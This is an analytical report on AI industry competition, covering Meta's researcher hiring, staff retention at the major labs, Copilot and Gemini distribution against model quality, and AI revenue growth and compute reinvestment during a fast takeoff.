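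Tulloch initially refused Meta, but he joined in October 2025 and left in September 2026. He had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Two other recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining Meta. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI.

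The campaign also unsettled Meta's existing staff. In August 2025 Wang reorganised the new lab, and Fortune reported that Meta expected some executives to leave and was closing at least one team. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and one of the best-known AI researchers, left soon afterwards to found a start-up.

### What the lab produced

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the new organisation. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, has scored most of its models:

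| Release | Model | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | Fourth |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Fifth at best |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, in limited preview | 62 | Third |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Joint second |
| October 2026, on a new version of the index | Muse Wonder | 44 | Eighth at best |

The April and July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), September's from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index* (2026), and Muse Wonder Full's from *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Only the positions are comparable across dates, because Artificial Analysis has revised its index. Muse Spark's score fell from 52 in April to 43 by July, although the model had not changed.

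The last revision of the index matters most for judging Meta. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in late October and based 60% of the index on tests with private questions or answers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. Muse Wonder is the weaker of Meta's two October models, but developers can buy direct access to it, while Muse Wonder Full comes only with a subscription to Meta's coding tool.

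Meta does better with small models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

Meta went from an embarrassing release to close to the frontier in about a year, but none of these models came first. It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the new people, because Meta also spent heavily. Its capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025 and should nearly double in 2026. Zuckerberg said in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint podcast, 2026) that he committed $100 billion or more when "we haven't seen the models yet". But Meta already had far more compute than DeepSeek when it released Llama 4, so compute alone had not been enough.

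### Counting who leaves and who stays

Two companies publish most of the numbers on researchers' moves. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. Zeki Data, a British firm that sells information about technical talent, used public information in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

| | Still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 | Research staff hired for each one lost |
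|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

The first column is from SignalFire (2025) and covers 2023 and 2024, before Meta's campaign. The second is also from SignalFire, in *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, as reported by OODA Loop. The last is from Zeki, as reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Meta's first two figures include many employees who don't work on AI, because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire (2026) still could not count Meta's AI staff separately and gave no new retention rates for the other labs.

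A fast-growing company has a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no more loyal, so Zeki's figures exaggerate the differences. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic would have lost about 7 researchers for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. That is a threefold gap, compared with a fourfold gap in hires per departure. SignalFire's retention rates imply a smaller gap still, with about 11% of new staff leaving each year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI.

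SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. If these ratios compare the number of people who moved in each direction, differences in company size explain part of them. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 engineers and Anthropic has 300. If 80 move to Anthropic and 10 move to OpenAI, the ratio is 8 to 1, but an OpenAI engineer is only about 2.4 times as likely to move as an Anthropic engineer.

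There is less data on xAI, which SignalFire left out because the company was too new. TensorFeed, a news site, reports that none of Elon Musk's 11 co-founders remained by April 2026. Even so, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index in July, three points more than Meta's best model at the time.

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has changed most, from about 12 researchers hired for each one lost in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

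Zeki also describes a net loss of expertise in language models, because specialists were 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left, though the new ones may have been less experienced.

### Why people move

Counts of moves can't show why people moved. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta may get both higher pay and more compute, and one who joins Anthropic may want its shares, its colleagues or its approach to safety. The timing of moves and the exceptions to the overall pattern are more informative.

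**Prestige.** SignalFire's data show that Anthropic hired well in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI had about ten times its revenue and, for much of that time, better models. DeepMind's ratio fell over the same years in which Google caught up with OpenAI. Neither fits the idea that researchers simply follow the best models. Prestige among researchers may depend on something other than benchmarks, but then it is only loosely connected to having the best models.

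Zuckerberg argued that Meta could offer more compute per researcher than rivals like OpenAI. No company publishes its compute per researcher. Google's large supply of chips did not keep DeepMind's staff from leaving, so compute is probably not the deciding factor for most people who already have plenty.

Meta's hiring shows that pay and equity can outweigh a company's weak position. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, which had better models. Another 25% went to Anthropic.

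Many Anthropic employees turned Meta down, but this doesn't show how much mission mattered, because believing in the company's mission and expecting its shares to rise would have led to the same choice. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $170 billion in the summer of 2025 to $1.5 trillion when it listed. An employee who refused Meta and kept $12 million of Anthropic shares would have had about $106 million at the listing, or somewhat less after allowing for new shares. According to Axios, Amodei has worried that newer recruits come for the money.

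DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for leaving, including pay, morale and the shift from open-ended science to products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. A quarter of the leavers chose Anthropic, which also sells products, so dislike of product work can't explain their choice.

Anthropic's listing should help to distinguish employees who stay for the mission from those who stay mainly for their equity. Once employees can sell their shares, the second group will have less reason to remain, and departures during 2027 will show how large it was.

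### Leaving to start a rival

Some senior researchers leave for no existing company. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, then well ahead with its GPT-3 model. Investors have since funded many others:

| Start-up | Where its founders had worked | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | $124 million at first, $141.1 billion by June 2026 |
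| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI, for its best-known founder | About $3 billion by April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | OpenAI, for most founders | $2 billion in its first round |
| Ineffable Intelligence (2026) | DeepMind | $1.1 billion in its first round |

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start a company called Discovery Loop. TensorFeed estimates that venture investors put $27.9 billion into AI start-ups founded since January 2025 in that year, and $18.8 billion in early 2026. Most of these firms probably don't train frontier models, but the 2025 total is about four times what Anthropic spent on compute that year.

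A company's lead helps cause these departures, because success makes its senior staff more valuable to investors and their shares make them rich enough to take a risk. The company can replace them and keep the knowledge they had, but a competitor may now also know which experiments failed. California, where most American labs are, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind used such clauses in Britain, lasting up to a year, which may have helped it retain staff.

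Start-ups lose people just as easily. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Luke Metz, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Anthropic is so far the only start-up of this kind to have overtaken the company its founders left.

### What a concentration of stars adds

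Economists have studied whether brilliant colleagues make one another more productive, mostly among academics and inventors. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang looked at 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Because the timing of the deaths was not chosen, this is good evidence that the stars had been helping their collaborators, though the effect is modest. Fabian Waldinger (2012) studied German universities after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and other scientists in 1933, and found no sign that losing colleagues in the same department reduced the output of those who remained.

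*How Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) is closer to Meta's situation. It studied evolutionary biology departments that hired a star. Existing staff who worked on related topics became more productive, while unrelated colleagues became less so, and the two effects cancelled out. The main benefit was better recruiting afterwards, especially for departments in the middle of the rankings. Likewise, an AI lab that is behind gains more from its first famous recruits than a leader does from a few more, and the people whose work doesn't fit the new plan suffer.

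Stars may also do worse after a move. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eloise Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) followed star analysts on Wall Street and found that their performance dropped for at least five years on average when they changed employer. Analysts who moved with teammates or to a firm with better resources kept their performance. Meta offered both advantages, at least to groups such as the three researchers from Zurich. Two more AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper to Anthropic.

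The benefits of clustering also reach rivals. Enrico Moretti (2021) measured how inventors' patent output varied with the number of inventors in their field in the same city. His main estimate is an elasticity of about 0.07, which means doubling the local cluster raises each inventor's output by about 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so a researcher who moves between them does not change the city's pool of expertise.

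### Does talent follow the lead or create it?

The argument that talent creates a lead rests mainly on Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic retained its researchers unusually well in 2023 and 2024, then overtook OpenAI with a smaller compute budget. Meta replaced much of its team and recovered within a year. Neither example isolates the effect of talent, because Anthropic also made a good bet on coding and Meta also doubled its spending.

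There is less evidence that talent follows a lead. Anthropic attracted researchers before it was ahead, and Meta attracted them while it was behind. Anthropic's lead could now be helping it hire the people it needs to stay ahead, since its sales and share price let it offer more than in 2024, and it is the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. But OpenAI and Meta are still hiring from the same small group, and Meta's best offers went to people at companies that were ahead of it.

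The effect of losing researchers is the least certain part. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third in November 2026, five months after Shazeer and Jumper left, but the two researchers had probably worked on some of the research behind it. If departures slow Google down, the effect should appear in its 2027 models.

The talent loop looks weak on present evidence, with a gain well below 1. A lead makes hiring easier, but it also raises what rivals and investors will pay for the leader's staff. Meta's spending got it close to the frontier. A start-up without an advertising business to fund the salaries would have found that much harder, so the cost of talent may still protect the richest few companies from everyone else.

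## Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini: distribution against model quality

Meta used profits from an older business to pay its researchers. Microsoft and Google had such profits too, and billions of people already used their software. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, both companies could offer those people their own assistants. Microsoft's is Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Google's is Gemini, which shares its name with the models behind it. If access to existing users can make up for a weaker product, a lead in model quality brings in less revenue, which weakens the revenue loop.

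### How distribution could stand in for quality

People don't have to look for an assistant that comes with their phone or browser. Google can make Gemini open from the button that used to open its older voice assistant, and Microsoft can put Copilot on the Windows taskbar. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) lists 13 Google products with more than a billion users each. Five of them, including Android and Chrome, have more than 3 billion each.

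Bundling adds the assistant to a product the customer already buys, so a separate subscription to a rival looks like paying twice. Access to mail and files lets the assistant answer questions that an outside chatbot can't, such as what a client agreed to last month. Existing contracts help with large companies, whose lawyers and security staff have already approved Microsoft and would have to review a new supplier from scratch.

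Suppose one assistant reaches a billion people through their phones and 10% keep using it. A better assistant, which has to attract people on its own, reaches 200 million and 50% keep using it. Both end up with 100 million users, so wider distribution has made up for the first assistant's much lower quality. But if only 2% kept using the first assistant, it would have 20 million users.

### Copilot's paid seats

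Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to businesses in November 2023, for $30 per user per month on top of their Office subscription. The table compares paid Copilot seats with all Office seats that businesses pay for.

| | Copilot seats | Office seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | About 450 million | About 4% |
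| July 2026 | Over 30 million | Over 450 million | About 7% |
| October 2026 | No new figure | 470 million | Unknown |

The January figures come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), the April and July figures from *Microsoft* (Foley, 2026), and the October total from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

Copilot took more than two years to reach its first 15 million seats and about six months to add the next 15 million. According to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), Microsoft gave no new user total in October but said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter. Microsoft (2026) lists NHS England, which is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff, among its large customers.

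At full price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Foley reports that many customers get 20% to 40% off. An average discount of 30% would reduce the total to about $7.6 billion. Anthropic, which has no office software, had sales of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Approved by the company, passed over by the staff

Most large companies allow Copilot. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of 3,003 American business decision makers, found that 73% of those at companies with 5,000 or more employees said their company had approved it or was using it. The figures were 47% for Gemini, 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise and 20% for Anthropic's Claude. The survey counts a company even if only a few employees may use the product, so these results are compatible with Copilot having about 7% of Office seats.

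Surveys of workers rank the products differently. In PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, an April 2026 survey of 2,663 American consumers, 73% of those who used AI at work used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini and 47% Copilot. *Platform vs. Point Solution* (Sneider, 2026) cites Recon Analytics data in which 76% of employees with a choice picked ChatGPT and 18% picked Copilot. TechRadar (2026) reports that Copilot accounts for about 1% of the office time that workers spend on AI tools, though such tracking may miss Copilot's use inside Word or Excel. In a survey reported by The American Bazaar, Microsoft's own employees chose Claude slightly more often than Copilot.

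Many workers were also used to ChatGPT before Microsoft offered them Copilot. TechRadar's *Microsoft is struggling to sell Copilot to corporations* explains that they had already tried it at home. The drug company Amgen bought 20,000 Copilot licences in 2024 but later expanded its use of ChatGPT because employees found it better for research and for summarising scientific papers, according to Tech Edition's *Microsoft Copilot faces resistance as office workers prefer ChatGPT*. Staff kept Copilot mainly for Outlook and Teams.

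Price and caution slowed sales too. Office subscribers get a basic Copilot chat at no extra charge, and many companies use only that. Others ran small trials first. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check* describes an Australian bank that tested a few hundred licences.

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models for most of this time. It had roughly the same model as ChatGPT and much better distribution, yet workers preferred ChatGPT. People judged the whole product, including its speed, design and how well it used their documents. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst quoted by Foley in January, concluded that Office wasn't much of an advantage in selling AI, but said Microsoft might just have integrated the two badly.

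Copilot's recent growth supports that second possibility. Microsoft says user satisfaction doubled over the three quarters to July, and that answers arrived 25% faster than a quarter earlier. But Microsoft was also offering discounts and had started selling E7, a $99 bundle that includes Copilot, security software and tools for managing agents. The product improvements, discounts and bundle came too close together to separate their effects on growth.

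### Models that Microsoft can swap

Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot in late 2025, partly to depend less on OpenAI, and has since added its own. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told investors in July that "every model is substitutable". *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft keeps an agent's memory and its knowledge of the customer outside the model, so customers can switch models without losing either.

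Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that by October Copilot's software was choosing the model for 90% of queries, and that Nadella wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to compete for every task. Microsoft also aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost.

Because Microsoft chooses which models Copilot uses, a small lead in model quality is less valuable to the company that has it. A Copilot user who never sees the model's name has no loyalty to its developer, and Microsoft can send easy work to its own cheaper models. A developer that falls behind for one quarter could lose its share of Copilot's traffic even if no customer decides to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have good reason to sell their own assistants directly.

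### Gemini's growth, release by release

Google released its first chatbot, Bard, in 2023 to poor reviews and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. That October, Gemini had 90 million monthly users, according to a court slide described in 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*. That was a few percent of the people who used Google's largest products, so distribution had done little to spread a product that few people wanted.

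The table shows later growth alongside the main changes in models and placement. Most of the user figures are milestones that Google chose to announce, so the growth rates are approximate.

| | Monthly users | New models and features | New placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 350 million | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Preinstalled on Samsung phones |
| May 2025 | 400 million | | |
| July 2025 | 450 million | | |
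| October 2025 | 650 million | Nano Banana image editor (August) | In the Chrome browser for American users |
| Early 2026 | Over 750 million | Gemini 3 (November) | Free premium plan for many customers of Jio, an Indian mobile network |
| May 2026 | Over 900 million | Answers that draw on a user's Google data | Continued replacement of Google Assistant on Android |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Daily Brief, a morning summary for paying users | |
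| October 2026 | Over 1 billion | Gemini 4 Argon, for paying consumers only | |

Gemini added about 50 million users a month in the winter of 2024–25, when Google started paying Samsung to preinstall the app. Growth then slowed to about 25 million a month before peaking at about 67 million a month between July and October 2025. Much of that jump came from the image generator Nano Banana, which Glitchwire (2026) describes as a viral success. People had made 5 billion images with it by mid-October.

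The release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 had less visible effect. It put Google at or near the top of most comparisons, but the app added only about 33 million users a month around that time. Better reasoning was probably harder for most people to notice than what an image editor did. Gemini 4 came too late to matter, because the app had already passed a billion users by 11 August, two months before Argon's release (9to5Google, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, adds that free accounts lost access to two of their three models from 9 October.

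Placement explains more about who the users are. Just over 100 million of Gemini's billion users are on Apple's mobile devices. Apple has more than a billion iPhones in use, so roughly one iPhone owner in ten uses the app. Android has over 3 billion users, and if most of Gemini's other 900 million users were among them, the share would approach three in ten. Some of those 900 million use only the web version, and iPhone and Android users differ in income and country, so preinstalling the app probably increases use by less than threefold. PYMNTS found a similar pattern in the United States, where 83% of iPhone users but only 65% of Android users in its survey had used ChatGPT.

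Monthly users are also a generous measure, since one accidental press of a button can count. Google's other figures suggest people are using the app more seriously. *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that daily requests rose more than sevenfold in a year while monthly users rose a little more than twofold, so the average user made about three times as many requests. Comscore, an audience measurement firm, estimated that Gemini's share of American prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not publish the size of its panel.

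Search gave Google a still larger audience. AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, most of whom saw them just because they had searched for something. AI Mode, a chatbot inside Search that people choose to open, passed a billion monthly users in about a year.

### Why Apple chose Gemini for Siri

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Gemini would underpin Apple's next generation of models and a more personal version of Siri. Apple said it had judged Google's technology the most capable foundation. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Google pays Apple far more than that to be its default search engine.

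So Google won its place in Siri with a good model, whereas it had to pay Apple for its place in search. Siri had been able to pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT since December 2024, but Apple still chose Google for the larger job. The companies said that the new features would run on Apple's devices and private servers, under Apple's name, so Google gains a customer but learns little from Siri's users. Apple could also replace Gemini later, as Microsoft can replace the models in Copilot.

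### Muse, Dots and the cost of leaving

Personal agents, a new kind of assistant, appeared in the autumn of 2026. They act for a user by sending email, browsing the web and buying things, so they need access to the user's accounts. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive plans, and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune. Meta's agent, Muse, has the advantage of Meta's own apps. Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

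That is quick, but Facebook alone had about 270 million monthly users in the two countries when Meta last published the number, so fewer than one in twenty had signed up for Muse. Those who did sign up may not use it every week.

Earlier chatbots had low switching costs, according to GeekWire, which cites Recon data showing that 28.8% of workers were willing to try a new platform. Agents could be harder to leave because of what they remember, what they can access and what they have learned to do.

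Memory by itself is a weak barrier to switching assistants. A user can ask one assistant to write out everything it remembers and paste the result into another, and Anthropic released a tool for this in early 2026. Account access is also easy to set up again, because connecting a mailbox takes a few clicks and two agents can use the same mailbox at once.

Routine jobs are harder to move. If someone has an agent do 20 recurring jobs, such as paying invoices or rebooking cancelled trains, and each takes 15 minutes to set up and check, moving them all to a rival takes five hours. If the rival saves an extra hour a month, the user needs five months to make up that time. Leads among the top AI developers have recently lasted about that long or less, so a sensible user would often wait for the old agent to catch up. A user whose agent had wrongly spent their money would no longer have reason to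 wait.

The company that runs a user's accounts has a further advantage. The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* (2026) describes how Daily Brief draws on a user's inbox, calendar and task list, all of which Google may already hold. An outside agent can also connect to Gmail, but only on Google's terms. Microsoft offers agents an organised record of a business's documents, meetings and working relationships. Nearly 60,000 customers now use that record or related ones, so leaving Microsoft may become harder while changing models stays easy.

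If this happens, it will protect whichever company stores the memory and runs the routines. That could be OpenAI, if Dots become popular, but Google, Microsoft and Meta start with more of the relevant accounts.

### Paying for AI from other businesses

In the revenue loop, a company with weak AI sales buys less compute and falls further behind, but this barely applies to Microsoft and Google. Even at full price, 30 million Copilot seats would cover only about 6% of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026. Its other businesses fund the rest, as this table for the third quarter of 2026 shows.

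| | Microsoft | Alphabet (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92.3bn | $127.6bn |
| Operating profit | About $46bn | $40.6bn |
| Largest business | $63.9bn from cloud services, including Office subscriptions | $63.4bn from search and related services |
| Free cash flow | $18.6bn | Negative |
| Planned capital spending, 2026 | About $170bn | Up to $205bn |

Microsoft generated $58.0 billion in cash and spent $39.4 billion on buildings and equipment, leaving $18.6 billion in free cash flow. The Alphabet results come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Fortune reported Alphabet's spending plan.

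Alphabet's cash position shows that this kind of funding has limits too. מנדזיצקי (2026), in *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*, reports that the shares fell about 10% after the results, and lists negative cash flow, a loss on SpaceX shares and weaker earnings from AI Mode. The weaker earnings are a problem for Google because AI Mode could draw people away from the search pages that fund it.

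*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing, about two years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its own revenue, so Alphabet could survive a bad year for AI far more easily.

The two companies also profit when other AI developers do well. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Microsoft made a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter. On the October call, an analyst estimated that OpenAI accounted for 11% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue, which would be about $10 billion, or as much as OpenAI took in. Copilot's third place among workers therefore hurts Microsoft less.

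However, Microsoft's and Google's AI spending increasingly depends on AI revenue, because their cloud growth now relies heavily on selling compute for AI. If demand fell sharply, Google would still have search and Microsoft would still have Office, but both would be paying for data centres that customers no longer needed.

### Consumers and business buyers

Google's growth is the best evidence for the argument that distribution decides which AI assistant people use. Gemini went from 90 million users to a billion in under two years, and AI Mode reached a billion even faster. Google has reached people who would never have compared models, and Comscore estimates that it has taken a large share of American use from ChatGPT. Microsoft has a similar advantage with large employers. They approve Copilot more often than any rival, and some buy it for hundreds of thousands of staff at a time.

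Copilot is also the best evidence that quality matters more than distribution. It had the strongest position in office software, used the same models as ChatGPT and was approved for use on workers' computers, but two years after its launch only about one in thirty Office seats had it. Gemini had distribution through Android and Chrome in 2024 but attracted few people until the product improved. Anthropic built the largest AI revenue of any developer with hardly any distribution of its own, though cloud providers helped to sell its models.

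Among consumers, distribution has mattered most for getting people to try an assistant, and an obviously useful feature has mattered more than benchmark scores. ChatGPT's early lead made using it a habit, which persisted even on phones where Gemini was the default. In business, contracts and security approval count heavily when head office buys one tool for everyone, but programmers and researchers who choose for themselves pick what works best. In the Morning Consult survey, 78% of decision makers at the largest companies called the accuracy and quality of answers very important, and 52% said the same of total cost. Only 27% had a single main platform, so a large company can buy Copilot for everyone and Claude for its engineers.

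I find the quality argument more convincing for the work that pays best, at least so far. Coding and other long tasks bring in far more money per user than chat, and their buyers notice when a model fails. Distribution still weakens any feedback loop that depends on consumers, because fewer of them choose a better model when their phone already has a good enough assistant. Most of that distribution belongs to companies that don't have the best model, which makes it harder for a leader without an installed base, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to turn a small lead into a growing one.

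## Selling AI labour during a fast takeoff

Microsoft and Google mostly sell AI as an addition to software customers already pay for. An agent that could do a skilled worker's whole job would be priced against that worker's wage instead, and the first firm to sell one might earn far more than any AI company does today. It could spend the money on compute to run more agents and build better ones. Whether that would widen its lead over rivals a few months behind depends largely on how fast AI is improving at the time. Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last between a few months and a few years.

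### Why revenue could jump

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, points out that an AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. At $100 an hour, which millions of Americans earn, a year of that work comes to $876,000. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, recorded in 2023, he compared the same wage with the price of an AI chip, then tens of thousands of dollars. A $35,000 chip doing $100 of work an hour would pay for itself in 350 hours, or about 15 days.

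This calculation assumes that one chip can do one person's job. Shulman thinks a single Nvidia H100 may do about as much computation as a human brain, but the software would have to use it as efficiently as a brain does. If each agent needed 100 chips, the chips would take 35,000 hours, or four years, to earn back their price, and many would be out of date by then.

The market for labour is also much larger than the market for software. Workers earn roughly half of world output, more than $50 trillion a year. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye, or about 0.2% of world wages. Capturing 1% of those wages would bring in about $500 billion a year.

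A firm that has trained one capable agent can run as many copies as its chips allow, without recruiting or training anyone. Shulman estimates that, historically, each doubling of the world's compute has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. Computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so extra calculations were worth less and less. If AI could do almost any task, doubling the compute would be more like doubling the workforce, and Shulman expects that revenue would then at least double too.

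In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect a more gradual rise. Before anyone builds an agent that replaces skilled workers, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is almost as valuable. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. On this view, the firm's customers will already be using weaker agents, perhaps a rival's. If the weaker agent does $80 of work an hour and the new one does $100, the new one is worth only $20 an hour more.

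Some of Christiano's critics think AI systems could be nearly useless until they cross a threshold, just as chimpanzees have no industry despite being closely related to humans. Revenue could then jump, but the takeoff might be over before the firm collected the money and received any chips. Reinvesting revenue in hardware can entrench a leader only if the takeoff is fast enough for a few months' lead to matter but slow enough for sales to pay for the hardware.

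Economic statistics would give little early warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people and that their output triples every year. AI output is then only about 1% of human output four years before the two are equal. If human output stays constant, the economy grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% over those four years, and doubles in the fifth. The seller's revenue could triple every year for several years before anyone noticed a change in national growth.

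In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that American growth stayed at about 2% a year through electricity, modern chemistry and computers. His opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, replies that none of them was a general substitute for human labour. Steady growth so far doesn't settle the argument, because AI sales are only about a thousandth of the world economy.

### A three-month lead at different speeds

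Suppose a follower reaches each level of revenue three months after the leader. If both firms' revenue multiplies by *g* each year, the leader always has *g* to the power of one quarter times the follower's revenue.

| Revenue growth per year | Leader's revenue for each $1 of the follower's | Leader's share of their combined revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | $1.36 | 58% |
| 10 times | $1.78 | 64% |
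| 100 times | $3.16 | 76% |

The first two rates come from trends that Epoch AI fitted to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The third is a guess at the rate a fast takeoff might bring.

If growth is steady, the ratio of the leader's revenue to the follower's stays the same. If both firms grow tenfold a year for two years, both end up a hundred times larger, and the leader still earns $1.78 for each $1 the follower earns. The ratio rises only if growth speeds up or the time lead lengthens. At tenfold growth, a six-month lead would give the leader 3.16 times the follower's revenue.

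Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that growth might speed up by itself. Once AI can do most work, an economy can turn its output into more AI and robots, which produce more output, so larger economies grow faster. He mainly discusses countries, but the same arithmetic applies to firms. Suppose the follower has $100 billion of revenue, the leader has $136 billion, and each firm's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. In the first year the follower grows by 33% and the leader by 52%. After two years they have $200 billion and $425 billion. The leader's revenue has risen from 1.36 times the follower's to 2.1 times, although the follower has stayed 13 months behind throughout.

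Such growth cannot last, because the market for existing jobs is finite. Davidson forecast in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. If sales kept pace with capability and prices tracked today's wages, revenue would grow fivefold over those three years, multiplying by about 1.7 each year. A three-month lead would then bring only 14% more revenue. The leader's best chance to pull away in revenue would come earlier, while agents were taking the first few percent of jobs, or later, if the whole economy began to grow much faster.

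### When the leader's share of new compute grows

Suppose each firm spends all its revenue on compute, and its compute determines its revenue in the next round. A firm with 1% more revenue buys 1% more compute, so the loop gain depends only on how much that extra compute raises revenue. In the table, the leader starts with 1.78 times the follower's revenue.

| Extra revenue from 1% more compute | Leader's share of new compute, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
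|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 64% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 1% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 1.2% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 73% |

The shares diverge only if 1% more compute brings in more than 1% more revenue. Running 1% more copies of the same agent at the same price raises revenue by 1%. For revenue to rise by more than that, the extra compute also has to make the agents better or take customers from the rival.

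The 0.2% is Shulman's historical figure for the whole computer industry, so it may understate what a single firm can gain from a rival. OpenAI's revenue grew about as fast as its data centres' power capacity between 2023 and 2025, which suggests a figure near 1%. But a gigawatt of newer chips does more computing than a gigawatt of older ones, so revenue grew more slowly than computing capacity.

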